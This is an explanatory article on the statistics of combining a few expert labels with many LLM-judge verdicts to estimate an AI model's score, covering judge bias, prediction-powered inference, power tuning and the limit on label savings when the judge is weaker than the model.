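# Statistical limits on replacing ground-truth labels with weaker AI judges

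## Estimating a model's score from a few labels and many AI verdicts

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many of its outputs are right. Most of the work is deciding which outputs are right. Evaluators can grade a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, code by running tests, and a formal proof with a proof checker, but someone who knows the field has to read a legal memo or a summary of a patient's records. An output's ground-truth label, written *s*, is the verdict that evaluators accept as correct, whatever its source. It equals 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong.

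Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often have a second AI model do the grading. This model is called the judge, and the grade it gives to one output is its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge", where an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The paper reported that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Verdicts are cheap but sometimes wrong. The statistical problem is how to combine many verdicts with a small number of labels, and how many labels this saves.

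### What a label costs

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which tests models on work from 44 occupations, illustrates the high end of what expert labels cost. Experts compare a model's work product with one by a human professional. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average review takes 109 minutes and costs about $86, based on median wages that probably understate what such experienced people charge. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons and costs roughly $170,000. The actual cost may be lower, since the 109 minutes is for a grader's first look at a task. Research work can take even longer to grade. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents tried to replicate machine-learning papers, and an expert can need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Other labels take much less time. In *Automating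 Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took about ten minutes to rate one AI-written summary of a patient's records.

On those same summaries, an AI judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. The PaperBench judge cost around $66 per submission, or roughly 16 cents for each of some 400 pass-or-fail criteria. Short texts cost far less to judge. The figures in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) for three low-priced language models work out to between about 40 cents and $4 per thousand verdicts. One GDPval review costs as much as 20,000 verdicts from the most expensive of these models, but this comparison overstates the models' price advantage because they had far less to read.

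Labels are still needed because AI verdicts are not reliable enough to replace them. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts. Whether the five-point gap matters depends on the direction of the grader's errors, which the agreement rate does not measure.

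### A model and a judge that are both right nine times in ten

If a model is right on 90% of items, and a judge gives the correct verdict 90% of the time on both right and wrong outputs, the judge's verdicts on 1,000 outputs will on average be as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Output is wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

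This table gives nearly every important quantity. Its symbols follow *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024).

The true score, *b*, is the share of outputs that would be correct under ground-truth labels (900 of 1,000, or 0.90). The judge's sensitivity, *p*, is the share of correct outputs that it passes (810 of 900, or 0.90), and its specificity, *q*, is the share of wrong outputs that it fails (90 of 100, or 0.90). Youden's index, *J*, is *p* + *q* − 1, which is 0.8 here. A perfect judge would have a *J* of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information would have a *J* of 0. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which the verdict matches the label, which is (810 + 90)/1,000, or 0.90.

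The average verdict, however, is not 0.90. The judge passes 820 outputs out of 1,000:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Judge bias is the average verdict minus the true score, here 0.82 − 0.90, or −8 percentage points. Correct outputs outnumber incorrect ones nine to one, so the judge has nine times as many chances to fail a correct output as to pass an incorrect one. It fails 90 correct outputs, which are half of the 180 it fails in total, and passes only 10 incorrect ones, so the two kinds of error do not cancel.

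Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the average verdict in a form that makes the pattern general:

average verdict = *J* × *b* + (1 − *q*).

With the numbers above, this is 0.8*b* + 0.1. A model with a true score of 30% would be scored at 34%, one at 50% would be scored correctly, and one at 90% would be scored at 82%. An imperfect judge of this kind moves every score towards a fixed point that depends on its two error rates, so models below that point look better than they are and models above it look worse. Lee and colleagues' example is a more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for which the fixed point is 75%.

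Collecting more verdicts does not remove the judge's bias. With 10,000 verdicts, the usual 95% interval around the judge's score runs from about 81.2% to 82.8%, and with a million it narrows further around 82%, which is still the wrong score. An estimate from 14 expert labels drawn at random has a typical error of eight points, the same size as the judge's bias, so in this example an unlimited supply of uncorrected verdicts is about as accurate as those 14 labels.

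*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a habit in published papers of checking a judge against some human ratings, reporting high agreement, and then running significance tests on the judge's raw scores as though humans had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, this produces too many false positives, and for many common agreement measures the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that less noisy verdicts make a test more likely to detect a small remaining bias in the judge, which is then mistaken for a real effect.

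The agreement rate is a poor guide to bias. On the 90% model, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, like the judge in the table, yet it reports a score of 100% and its verdicts contain no information. A judge that catches every wrong output but also fails one in nine right outputs has 90% agreement too, and reports 80%. More generally, Dorner and colleagues prove that when the agreement rate is *r* and the true score lies between 1 − *r* and *r*, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction.

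### How precise 400 labels are

Labels have no bias of this sort, but a small sample of them is noisy. Variance measures the noise: it is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For a label that is 1 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, the variance is *b*(1 − *b*), here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging *n* independent labels divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the result:

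standard error = √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every evaluation score. For an observed score of 90% on 400 labels, it is √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the true score extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 87% to 93%.

A standard error of 1.5 points is not especially precise given the money and time that 400 labels take. At GDPval's rates, they cost about $34,000 and take more than 700 hours of expert time. Even at the physicians' ten minutes per label, they take 67 hours. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it to 0.75 points takes four times as many, or 1,600. The formula also assumes that evaluators draw the items independently. Several questions about the same passage of text carry less information than the same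 number of independent questions, and Miller found a benchmark on which the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Verdicts can reduce this noise to the extent that they correlate with the labels. The correlation is 0 when verdicts and labels are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. In the table, the share of outputs that are both right and passed is 0.81, while chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738. Dividing the difference, 0.072, by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances (0.30 for labels and 0.384 for verdicts), gives a correlation of 0.62. This is lower than the judge's 90% accuracy because, when 90% of outputs are right, much of the agreement would occur by chance.

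The label-efficiency factor, τ, is how many times more labels an evaluator would need without the judge to reach the same precision. A τ of 1 means that the judge is useless, and a τ of 2 means that it saves half the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that, for labels drawn at random, τ cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. In the running example ρ² is 0.39, so τ is at most 1.64. At that limit, about 244 labels combined with unlimited verdicts would give the same precision as 400 labels alone. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using when ρ² reaches 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the table falls just short of 0.4.

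### Scoring one model, comparing two, ranking many

All of the above concerns the score of a single model, which is the relevant quantity when deciding whether a system meets a fixed threshold. Judge bias carries over in full to this estimated score because nothing offsets it.

More often, evaluators want to know which of two models is better. If each has a true score near 90% and its own 400 labels, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), about 2.1 points, so evaluators could easily miss a real gap of two points. Running both models on the same questions helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.5 points under Miller's formula for paired comparisons. Part of the judge's bias may also cancel. The judge in the table would give a 90% model 82% and an 85% model 78%, which shrinks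 the gap from five points to four but keeps the order the same. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. If they differ, raw verdicts can reverse the order.

Ranking ten models with 400 labels each takes 4,000 labels, and there are 45 pairs of models to tell apart. Evaluators can also have the judge or the expert compare two answers side by side and pick the better one, in which case *s* equals 1 when the expert prefers the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them.

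### How many of the 400 labels can the judge replace?

The planning problem is to determine how many human labels an evaluator needs for a target precision when AI ratings supplement them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) poses this problem and supports replacing human labels entirely only in low-stakes settings where the thing being measured is well defined. In the running example, the target is a standard error of 1.5 points, which requires 400 human labels without a judge. Researchers have given five different answers to the planning problem.

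- A small random sample of labels can measure the judge's bias and remove it (this is debiasing), so that cheap verdicts replace as many labels as their correlation with the labels allows.
- When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, and evaluators draw the labelled items at random, no debiasing method saves more than about half the labels.
- Evaluators can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a calibration set of outputs that carry both a verdict and a label, and reuse those rates to correct the scores of later models at little or no further labelling cost.
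- Random drawing wastes expert time, and experts who label mainly the items on which the judge is likely to be wrong can reach the same precision with fewer labels.
- Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge can be more accurate than the model it grades, and can then replace well over half of the labels.

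## The case for correcting cheap verdicts with a small labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists rather than for people who grade AI models. They imagine a researcher whose machine-learning system predicts something, such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms, with far less effort than people need to establish it by hand. If she treated the predictions as measurements, their errors would bias her conclusions. If she used only the few galaxies that people have checked, her conclusions would be valid but imprecise. An evaluator with 400 expert labels and thousands of AI verdicts faces the same choice.

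Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that she can avoid both problems by using the checked cases to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracting that error from the estimate based on the predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid "without making any assumptions on the machine-learning algorithm that supplies the predictions", so an evaluator doesn't need a theory of how the judge makes mistakes or an audit of its biases. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. As AI judges improve, the intervals narrow without any change to the statistics.

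### Building the estimator

Let *v* be the judge's verdict on an output, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The evaluator draws *n* outputs at random and obtains both a label and a verdict for each. The judge alone grades *N* further outputs from the same source. The PPI estimate of the true score is

estimate = (average of *v* over the *N* outputs) + (average of *s* − *v* over the *n* outputs).

Suppose that in the running example the judge grades 20,000 unlabelled outputs in addition to the 400 labelled ones, and passes about 82% of them. A typical labelled sample contains 36 correct outputs that the judge fails, each with a gap (label minus verdict) of +1, and 4 wrong outputs that it passes, each with a gap of −1. The gap is zero for the other 360. The average gap is 32/400, or 8 percentage points, and adding it to 82% gives the true score of 90%.

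The proof that this works in general takes one line. The expected value of an average is the expected value of a single draw, written E, so

E[estimate] = E[*v*] + E[*s*] − E[*v*] = E[*s*] = *b*.

The estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because the expected verdict cancels. This holds even for a judge that tosses a coin or passes every answer longer than 200 words.

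The cancellation requires the expected verdict to be the same in both groups of outputs, so the evaluator has to choose the labelled ones at random. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) apply PPI to the evaluation of AI models in *AutoEval Done Right*. They warn that the guarantees lapse if the labelled items come from a different population or if evaluators did not pick them uniformly, and they derive a modified estimator for such cases. The judge must also be independent of the labels. If an evaluator keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 labels, the gap on those 400 outputs will be smaller than the gap on the other 20,000, and the correction will be too small.

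### When the correction is worse than having no judge

Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. The two averages come from different outputs, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

variance = Var(*v*)/*N* + Var(*s* − *v*)/*n*.

With many verdicts, the first term is negligible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the second term using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. This equals the judge's error rate minus its squared bias, all divided by *n*. The judge in the running example is wrong on 10% of outputs and has a bias of −8 points, so the variance is (0.10 − 0.08²)/*n*, or 0.0936/*n*.

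The labels alone give a variance of 0.09/*n*. Here, adding a judge that is right nine times in ten makes the estimate slightly less precise, and the evaluator would need 416 labels to match the precision of 400 labels without the judge.

This happens because PPI with unlimited verdicts replaces the problem of estimating how often the model is wrong with that of estimating how often, and in which direction, the judge is wrong. Here the model and the judge both err on 10% of outputs, so the second problem is about as hard as the first. With a stronger model, the second problem is harder. If the same judge grades a model with a true score of 99%, the variance is about 0.0904/*n* for untuned PPI and 0.0099/*n* for the labels alone. Using the judge in this way would therefore require about nine times as many labels for the same precision.

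In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) list this among the original method's limitations and propose a fix they call power tuning.

### Choosing how much weight the verdicts get

The fix is to multiply the verdicts by a weight, λ. Rearranged, the tuned estimate is

estimate = (average label over *n*) + λ × (average verdict over *N* − average verdict over *n*).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge. Suppose that experts find 91.5% of the 400 labelled outputs right, and that the judge passes 84% of those outputs but only 82% of the other 20,000. The labelled sample probably contains more than its share of easy items. With a weight of 0.48, the evaluator lowers the estimate by about one point, to 90.5%. The verdicts improve the estimate only by correcting for chance differences between the labelled sample and the other outputs, so raising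 both pass rates by the same amount would not change it.

The term in brackets has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. This holds for graded scores as well as for pass-or-fail verdicts: *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same estimator with automatic metrics in place of a judge. What λ changes is the variance:

variance = Var(*s*)/*n* + λ² Var(*v*)(1/*n* + 1/*N*) − 2λ Cov(*s*, *v*)/*n*.

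Cov(*s*, *v*) is the covariance of labels and verdicts, the average product of their deviations from their means. It is 0.072 in the running example. The expression is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(*s*, *v*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*v*)].

With unlimited verdicts, λ* is 0.072/0.1476, or 0.488. This equals the difference in accuracy between the outputs the judge passes and those it fails. Of the outputs it passes, 810 in 820 (98.8%) are right, compared with 90 in 180 (50%) of those it fails, a difference of 48.8 percentage points. Untuned PPI treats this difference as 100 points, roughly twice its real value, which is why the judge did harm.

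Putting λ* back into the variance, and using the fact that the squared covariance is ρ² Var(*s*) Var(*v*), gives

variance = (Var(*s*)/*n*) × (1 − ρ² *N*/(*N* + *n*)).

The labels alone have a variance of Var(*s*)/*n*, so the label-efficiency factor is

τ = 1/(1 − ρ² *N*/(*N* + *n*)).

Because ρ² cannot be negative, τ cannot fall below 1. As *N* grows, τ tends to 1/(1 − ρ²), the upper limit that Dorner and colleagues use. In the running example, adding unlimited verdicts to the 400 labels reduces the standard error from 1.5 to 1.17 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 87.7% to 92.3%.

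Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the tuning in simulations with 10,000 unlabelled items and predictions made by adding random noise to the true values. When the noise was small, tuned and untuned PPI did about equally well. When it was large, tuned PPI behaved like an analysis that ignored the predictions. Tuning mattered most when the noise had the same variance as the true values. According to the formulas, the untuned estimate is then no better than one from labels alone, while the tuned estimate has about half the variance.

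An evaluator has to estimate λ* from the labelled outputs, which reintroduces a small bias. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the standard error. With several hundred labels the bias should be minor, but with a few dozen it is less clear that estimating λ* has no downside.

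### Why correlation sets the saving

With unlimited verdicts, correlation alone determines the saving.

| Correlation ρ | τ | Labels needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 39 |

Label savings grow slowly at low correlations and faster at high ones. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels. Saving half takes a correlation of at least 0.707, as Chaganty and colleagues point out. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly halves the number of labels still needed.

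Adding more verdicts has diminishing returns. In the running example with 400 labels, 400 extra verdicts give a τ of 1.24, 4,000 give 1.55, 20,000 give 1.62, and an infinite number would give 1.64. Most of the gain is reached once the unlabelled outputs outnumber the labelled ones by ten to one. Verdicts on the labelled outputs alone give no gain, because there is no average over a larger set to compare them with.

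Buying verdicts can still save money. With 20,000 verdicts, the evaluator needs about 246 labels instead of 400. The 154 saved labels would cost roughly $13,000 at GDPval's rates. The verdicts would cost $1,000 at five cents each, the price of Croxford and colleagues' judge on clinical summaries. These prices come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

The agreement rate, by contrast, hardly constrains τ at all. Each judge below agrees with the labels on 90% of outputs.

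| Judge | Model's true score | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | none | 1.00 |
| Right on 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones | 90% | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| Fails every wrong output and one in nine right ones | 90% | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| Right on 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones | 50% | 0.80 | 2.78 |
| Right on 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones | 99% | 0.26 | 1.07 |

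The judge that fails one in nine right outputs is the more biased of the two useful judges on the 90% model (it reports a score of 80%), but it saves more labels. Debiasing removes the bias, so the savings depend on how well a verdict separates right outputs from wrong ones. Even a judge that was always wrong would be extremely useful, because its correlation with the true labels would be −1 even though its agreement rate would be zero. The tuning weight would then be negative, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic explicitly allow when estimating a mean.

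The rows for the 50% and 99% models show that τ is not a property of the judge alone. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the covariance equals *J* × *b*(1 − *b*), where *J* is Youden's index, so

ρ² = *J*² × *b*(1 − *b*) / Var(*v*).

As the model improves, *b*(1 − *b*) shrinks towards zero, but the variance of the verdicts does not, because the judge still fails a tenth of the correct outputs. Nearly all of its fail verdicts are then false alarms, so they carry little information about which outputs are wrong. A judge's correlation measured on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's.

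### Where the method comes from

The estimator that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues use for averages is known to survey statisticians as the difference estimator, and they do not present it as new. A survey may have everyone's income from an old register but current income, which costs more to collect, only for a sample. The statistician averages the register income over the whole population, then adds the sample's average difference between current and register income. The related regression estimator first multiplies the register income by a fitted slope, and λ* plays the same role in tuned PPI.

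People who run computer simulations call the same method control variates. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they subtract a correlated quantity whose average they already know. Chaganty and colleagues took their estimator from this literature five years before the PPI paper. They also proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance.

The third ancestor is augmented inverse-probability weighting, which Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced in 1994 for studies with missing data. Here the missing data are the labels for the 20,000 unlabelled outputs. The analyst weights each labelled output by the inverse of its chance of having a label, so that it also stands in for unlabelled ones, and then adds a term built from predictions to reduce the noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that, for an average, using the raw verdicts as predictions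 gives PPI with a weight of 1/(1 + *n*/*N*), which is close to 1 when verdicts far outnumber labels. Predicting 98.8% for each pass and 50% for each fail, as the table of 1,000 outputs suggests, gives tuned PPI.

That equivalence explains a finding by Chen and colleagues, who show that the best estimator in large samples uses the average label at each value of the verdict. With two possible verdicts, a straight line passes through both averages, so tuned PPI attains the lowest possible variance. With scores from 1 to 10, the averages may lie on a curve, and a more flexible fit can do better. Chen and colleagues also prove that even untuned PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, a medical-testing method that solves for the true score from estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

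PPI mainly changed what the analyst has to know about the predictive model. Much of the earlier work fitted the model to the same data that it analysed, and its guarantees often rested on assumptions about that model. PPI takes a finished model from elsewhere and treats it as a black box. It also extends the correction beyond averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. In each case, the analyst uses the labelled data to measure how much the prediction errors distort the quantity of interest.

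### What the savings have been

Chaganty and colleagues tried the idea when the only automatic judges were simple metrics. They used BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which score a text by its overlap with a human-written reference, and a fourth metric that compared sentences as vectors. They collected about 10,000 crowdworker judgments on the output of summarisation and question-answering systems to compare the estimator with plain human averages. They found values of τ from about 1.08 to 1.15, which means the estimator needed 7–13% fewer labels.

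One cause was low correlation on individual outputs. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and the human judgments was 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE, typically because they gave the right answer in different words. ROUGE correlated well with human judgment when the researchers compared the average scores of whole systems. That kind of correlation is often a reason to trust a metric, but it does not reduce the number of labels needed to score one system.

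The other cause was noise in the human judgments. If γ is the variance among annotators rating the same output, relative to the variance in quality between outputs, Chaganty and colleagues obtain

τ = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is now the correlation between the metric and the average human opinion. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric could only have doubled the value of each label. The metric cannot predict the part of a rating that depends on who happened to give it. When the researchers asked people to edit each summary into good shape and measured the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36. This cost about $0.40 per summary rather than $0.15, and it also changed what they were measuring.

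The *Prediction-Powered Inference* paper, published in *Science*, has much better results on scientific problems with specialised predictors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues took fully labelled datasets, hid most of the labels, and repeated the analysis over many random splits. They counted how many labels each method needed to establish a finding at the 95% level, for example that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

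| Problem | Source of predictions | Labels with PPI | Labels alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | 316 | 799 | 2.5 |
| Galaxy shapes | Computer vision | 189 | 449 | 2.4 |
| Gene expression | Transformer model | 764 | 900 | 1.2 |
| Deforestation | Computer vision | 21 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Health insurance | Boosted trees | 5,569 | 6,653 | 1.2 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 177 | 282 | 1.6 |

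In all six applications, treating the predictions as measurements produced an interval that missed the true value. This is good evidence for the validity claim but weaker evidence about AI judges. None of the applications involves grading another model's answers, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is unusually accurate for its field. Even so, only two of the six ratios exceed 2.

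Boyeau and colleagues applied PPI to model evaluation in three experiments, two of them outside language. In the first, they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the verdict. Averaged over 250 random splits, PPI was equivalent to having about 50% more labels (a τ of roughly 1.5), and tuning made little difference. The second experiment compared seven models that predict how well mutated proteins function, with verdicts from an eighth model and labels from an assay of some 537,000 mutations. Untuned PPI did worse than labels alone, while tuned PPI again gained about 50%. The gain fell to 10% when a mediocre model was the judge, and tuning would give a weight of zero to a judge unrelated to the truth.

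The remaining experiment is the closest to how evaluators use AI judges today. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 votes on 20 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the same pairs, and the researchers kept only a few of the human votes as labels. They ranked the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and calculates the odds that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Tuned PPI corrects the function that this model minimises, just as it corrects an average. It increased the effective number of labels by 20–25%, and by 20–35% across the judges they tried, which saves about 17–26% of the human votes. The confidence intervals were narrower than with human votes alone and still contained the true values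 about as often as they should.

If the formula for an average roughly applies to these rankings, such gains correspond to a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 between the judge and the voters. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the judge, since better judges produced larger gains. But each label is also one visitor's preference between two chatbot answers, and different visitors would often choose differently. This disagreement imposes the ceiling that Chaganty and colleagues described on how many labels can be saved, and a more accurate judge would not raise it.

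## The case that a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The correlation between verdicts and labels limits how many labels tuned PPI can save. Dorner and colleagues work out how high that correlation can go when a newly released model may be better than any available judge, which is when evaluators most need help. They argue that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no debiasing method can cut the number of labels by more than half. They presented the result in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and revised the paper in January 2026.

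When evaluators label a random sample and both labels and verdicts are pass-or-fail, no unbiased method beats tuned PPI, so the limit τ ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²) applies to every unbiased method. If the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so τ is at most 2. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* proves that, with plenty of verdicts, the squared correlation ρ² equals the fraction of labels saved, so such a judge saves at most half of them.

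### Why no unbiased method beats tuned PPI

The paper's Theorem 5 uses the same set-up as PPI, with *n* labelled outputs and *N* outputs that have only the judge's verdict. The evaluator does not know the true score *b*, the sensitivity *p* or the specificity *q*. Each labelled output falls into one of four cells: right and passed, with probability *bp*; right and failed, with probability *b*(1 − *p*); wrong and passed, with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*); or wrong and failed, with probability (1 − *b*)*q*. For an unlabelled output, the evaluator sees only whether the judge passed it.

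The Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest possible variance of any unbiased estimator. It depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when an unknown quantity changes. Dorner and colleagues calculate the information in one labelled output and in one unlabelled output, multiply by *n* and *N* respectively, and add the results. They then use a computer algebra system to solve for the lowest possible variance of an estimate of *b*. This is exactly the variance of tuned PPI at its best weight, which is Var(*s*)(1 − ρ²)/*n* when verdicts are unlimited. Theorem 5 holds for every combination of *b*, *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1, whereas Chaganty and colleagues proved optimality only for the worst case.

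The algebra hides a fairly simple reason. The true score can be written as

true score = (share passed) × (accuracy among passed) + (share failed) × (accuracy among failed).

Verdicts on unlabelled outputs pin down the share passed, which is 82% in the running example, as precisely as the evaluator likes. They carry no information about the accuracy within each group (98.8% among passed outputs and 50% among failed ones), which only labels can supply. With unlimited verdicts the variance that remains is therefore

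(0.82 × 0.988 × 0.012 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5)/*n* = 0.055/*n*.

Labels alone give a variance of 0.09/*n*. Dividing 0.09 by 0.055 gives 1.64, the earlier value of τ. More than four-fifths of the remaining noise comes from the failed outputs, although they make up less than a fifth of all outputs.

The Cramér–Rao bound in this form covers only unbiased estimators, but Chen and colleagues' proof that tuned PPI is optimal in large samples also covers estimators with a slight bias in small ones. Accepting a little bias therefore leaves little room for improvement. They also analyse maximum likelihood, which picks the values of *b*, *p* and *q* that make the observed data most probable. As the number of verdicts grows, their formula for the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate reduces to the same Var(*s*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*. Like Dorner and colleagues, they assume that outputs are chosen for labelling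 purely at random.

### Why the squared correlation stops at one half

By Theorem 6, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the true score. Dorner and colleagues use the true score as a measure of the model's ability and the agreement rate as a measure of the judge's. When questions have two possible answers and the judge grades by answering them itself, the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy.

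The best judge under this condition fails every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. On 1,000 outputs from the 90% model, this is the judge described earlier, which fails all 100 wrong outputs and one in nine right ones. All 800 outputs that it passes are right. Of the 200 that it fails, half are right and half are wrong. Only this fifth of the outputs remains uncertain, but the uncertainty about each of them is as large as it can be.

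The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, divided by *n*, against 0.09/*n* for the labels alone. That gives a τ of 1.8. If the agreement rate and the true score both equal *x*, the judge fails a share 2(1 − *x*) of the outputs, and each of those has a variance of 1/4, so

τ = *x*(1 − *x*) / [2(1 − *x*)/4] = 2*x*.

Dorner and colleagues' proof gives ρ² = (2*x* − 1)/(2*x*) for this case, so τ = 2*x*. If *x* is at least two-thirds, no judge with an agreement rate of *x* can exceed this τ on a model at least that accurate. Below two-thirds, the formula differs and the cap is lower. The cap is 1.4 at 70%, 1.8 at 90% and 1.98 at 99%, so τ gets close to 2 only when the judge and the model are both nearly perfect.

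The judge in the running example reaches 1.64 rather than 1.8 because 10 of its 100 errors are wrong outputs that it passes, and those are hard to find among the 810 right outputs it also passes. The other 90 errors are right outputs that it fails. A judge that passes 50 wrong outputs and fails 50 right ones has no bias, but its τ is only 1.25.

To prove that no judge does better than the harsh judge, Dorner and colleagues write ρ² as a function of the agreement rate, the specificity, and the gap between the true score and the agreement rate, then maximize it one variable at a time. For any agreement rate and true score, the maximum lies at a specificity of 0 or 1. A judge with a specificity of 0 passes every wrong output, and its ρ² is at most 1/9. With a specificity of 1, ρ² can approach 1/2 but never exceeds it.

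The cap drops quickly once the model pulls ahead of the judge. The same formulas give these values for a judge with 90% agreement.

| Model's true score | Highest possible τ | Labels needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.80 | 222 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 281 |
| 99% | 1.09 | 367 |

On the 99% accurate model, even the best such judge marks 100 correct outputs as wrong to catch 10 wrong ones. So a judge that is only as accurate as the model can save at most half the labels, and an evaluator whose judge is much less accurate than the model should expect to save far less.

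A judge can also naturally come close to the bad end of the range, with a specificity of 0. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, and the model is right on every question the judge gets right. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and because there are only two options, both give the same wrong answer and the judge passes it. If the judge is right on 80% of 1,000 questions and the model is right on 90%, the judge passes 900 answers, including all 100 wrong ones, and every answer it fails is right. Its τ is about 1.01. Dorner and colleagues prove that τ cannot exceed 1.125 in any case of this kind. They cite earlier research on classifiers which found that the better of two usually gets right nearly everything the worse one does, so the example is less contrived than it looks.

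At GDPval's rates, a τ of 1.8 would cut the cost of the 400 labels from about $34,000 to about $19,000. Dorner and colleagues grant that doubling the effective sample can be useful, but point out that the number of labels needed stays in the same order of magnitude. The cap also leaves little room above Arawjo's recommended minimum ρ² of 0.4. A judge that meets the conditions of Theorem 6 can reach that minimum only if the model's true score is above about 83%, and even then its ρ² cannot exceed 0.5.

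### What a high agreement rate does not guarantee

Theorem 6 limits how many labels a judge can save, but a high agreement rate does not guarantee that it saves any. For example, suppose a model is right 94.7% of the time and a judge ignores the answers and passes 94.7% of them at random. Verdict and label are both positive on 89.7% of outputs (0.947 squared) and both negative on another 0.3%, so the judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Its bias is zero because its average verdict is also 94.7%, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are uncorrelated with them.

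Dorner and colleagues prove in Proposition 8 that such a judge exists for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. If a model is right 99.5% of the time, a judge that passes 99.5% of its answers at random agrees with the ground truth 99% of the time.

An unbiased judge is useless here because the evaluator doesn't know that its bias is zero. If she knew, she could rely on its verdicts and would need no labels. She has to measure the bias using labelled outputs, which in this case is as hard as measuring the true score directly.

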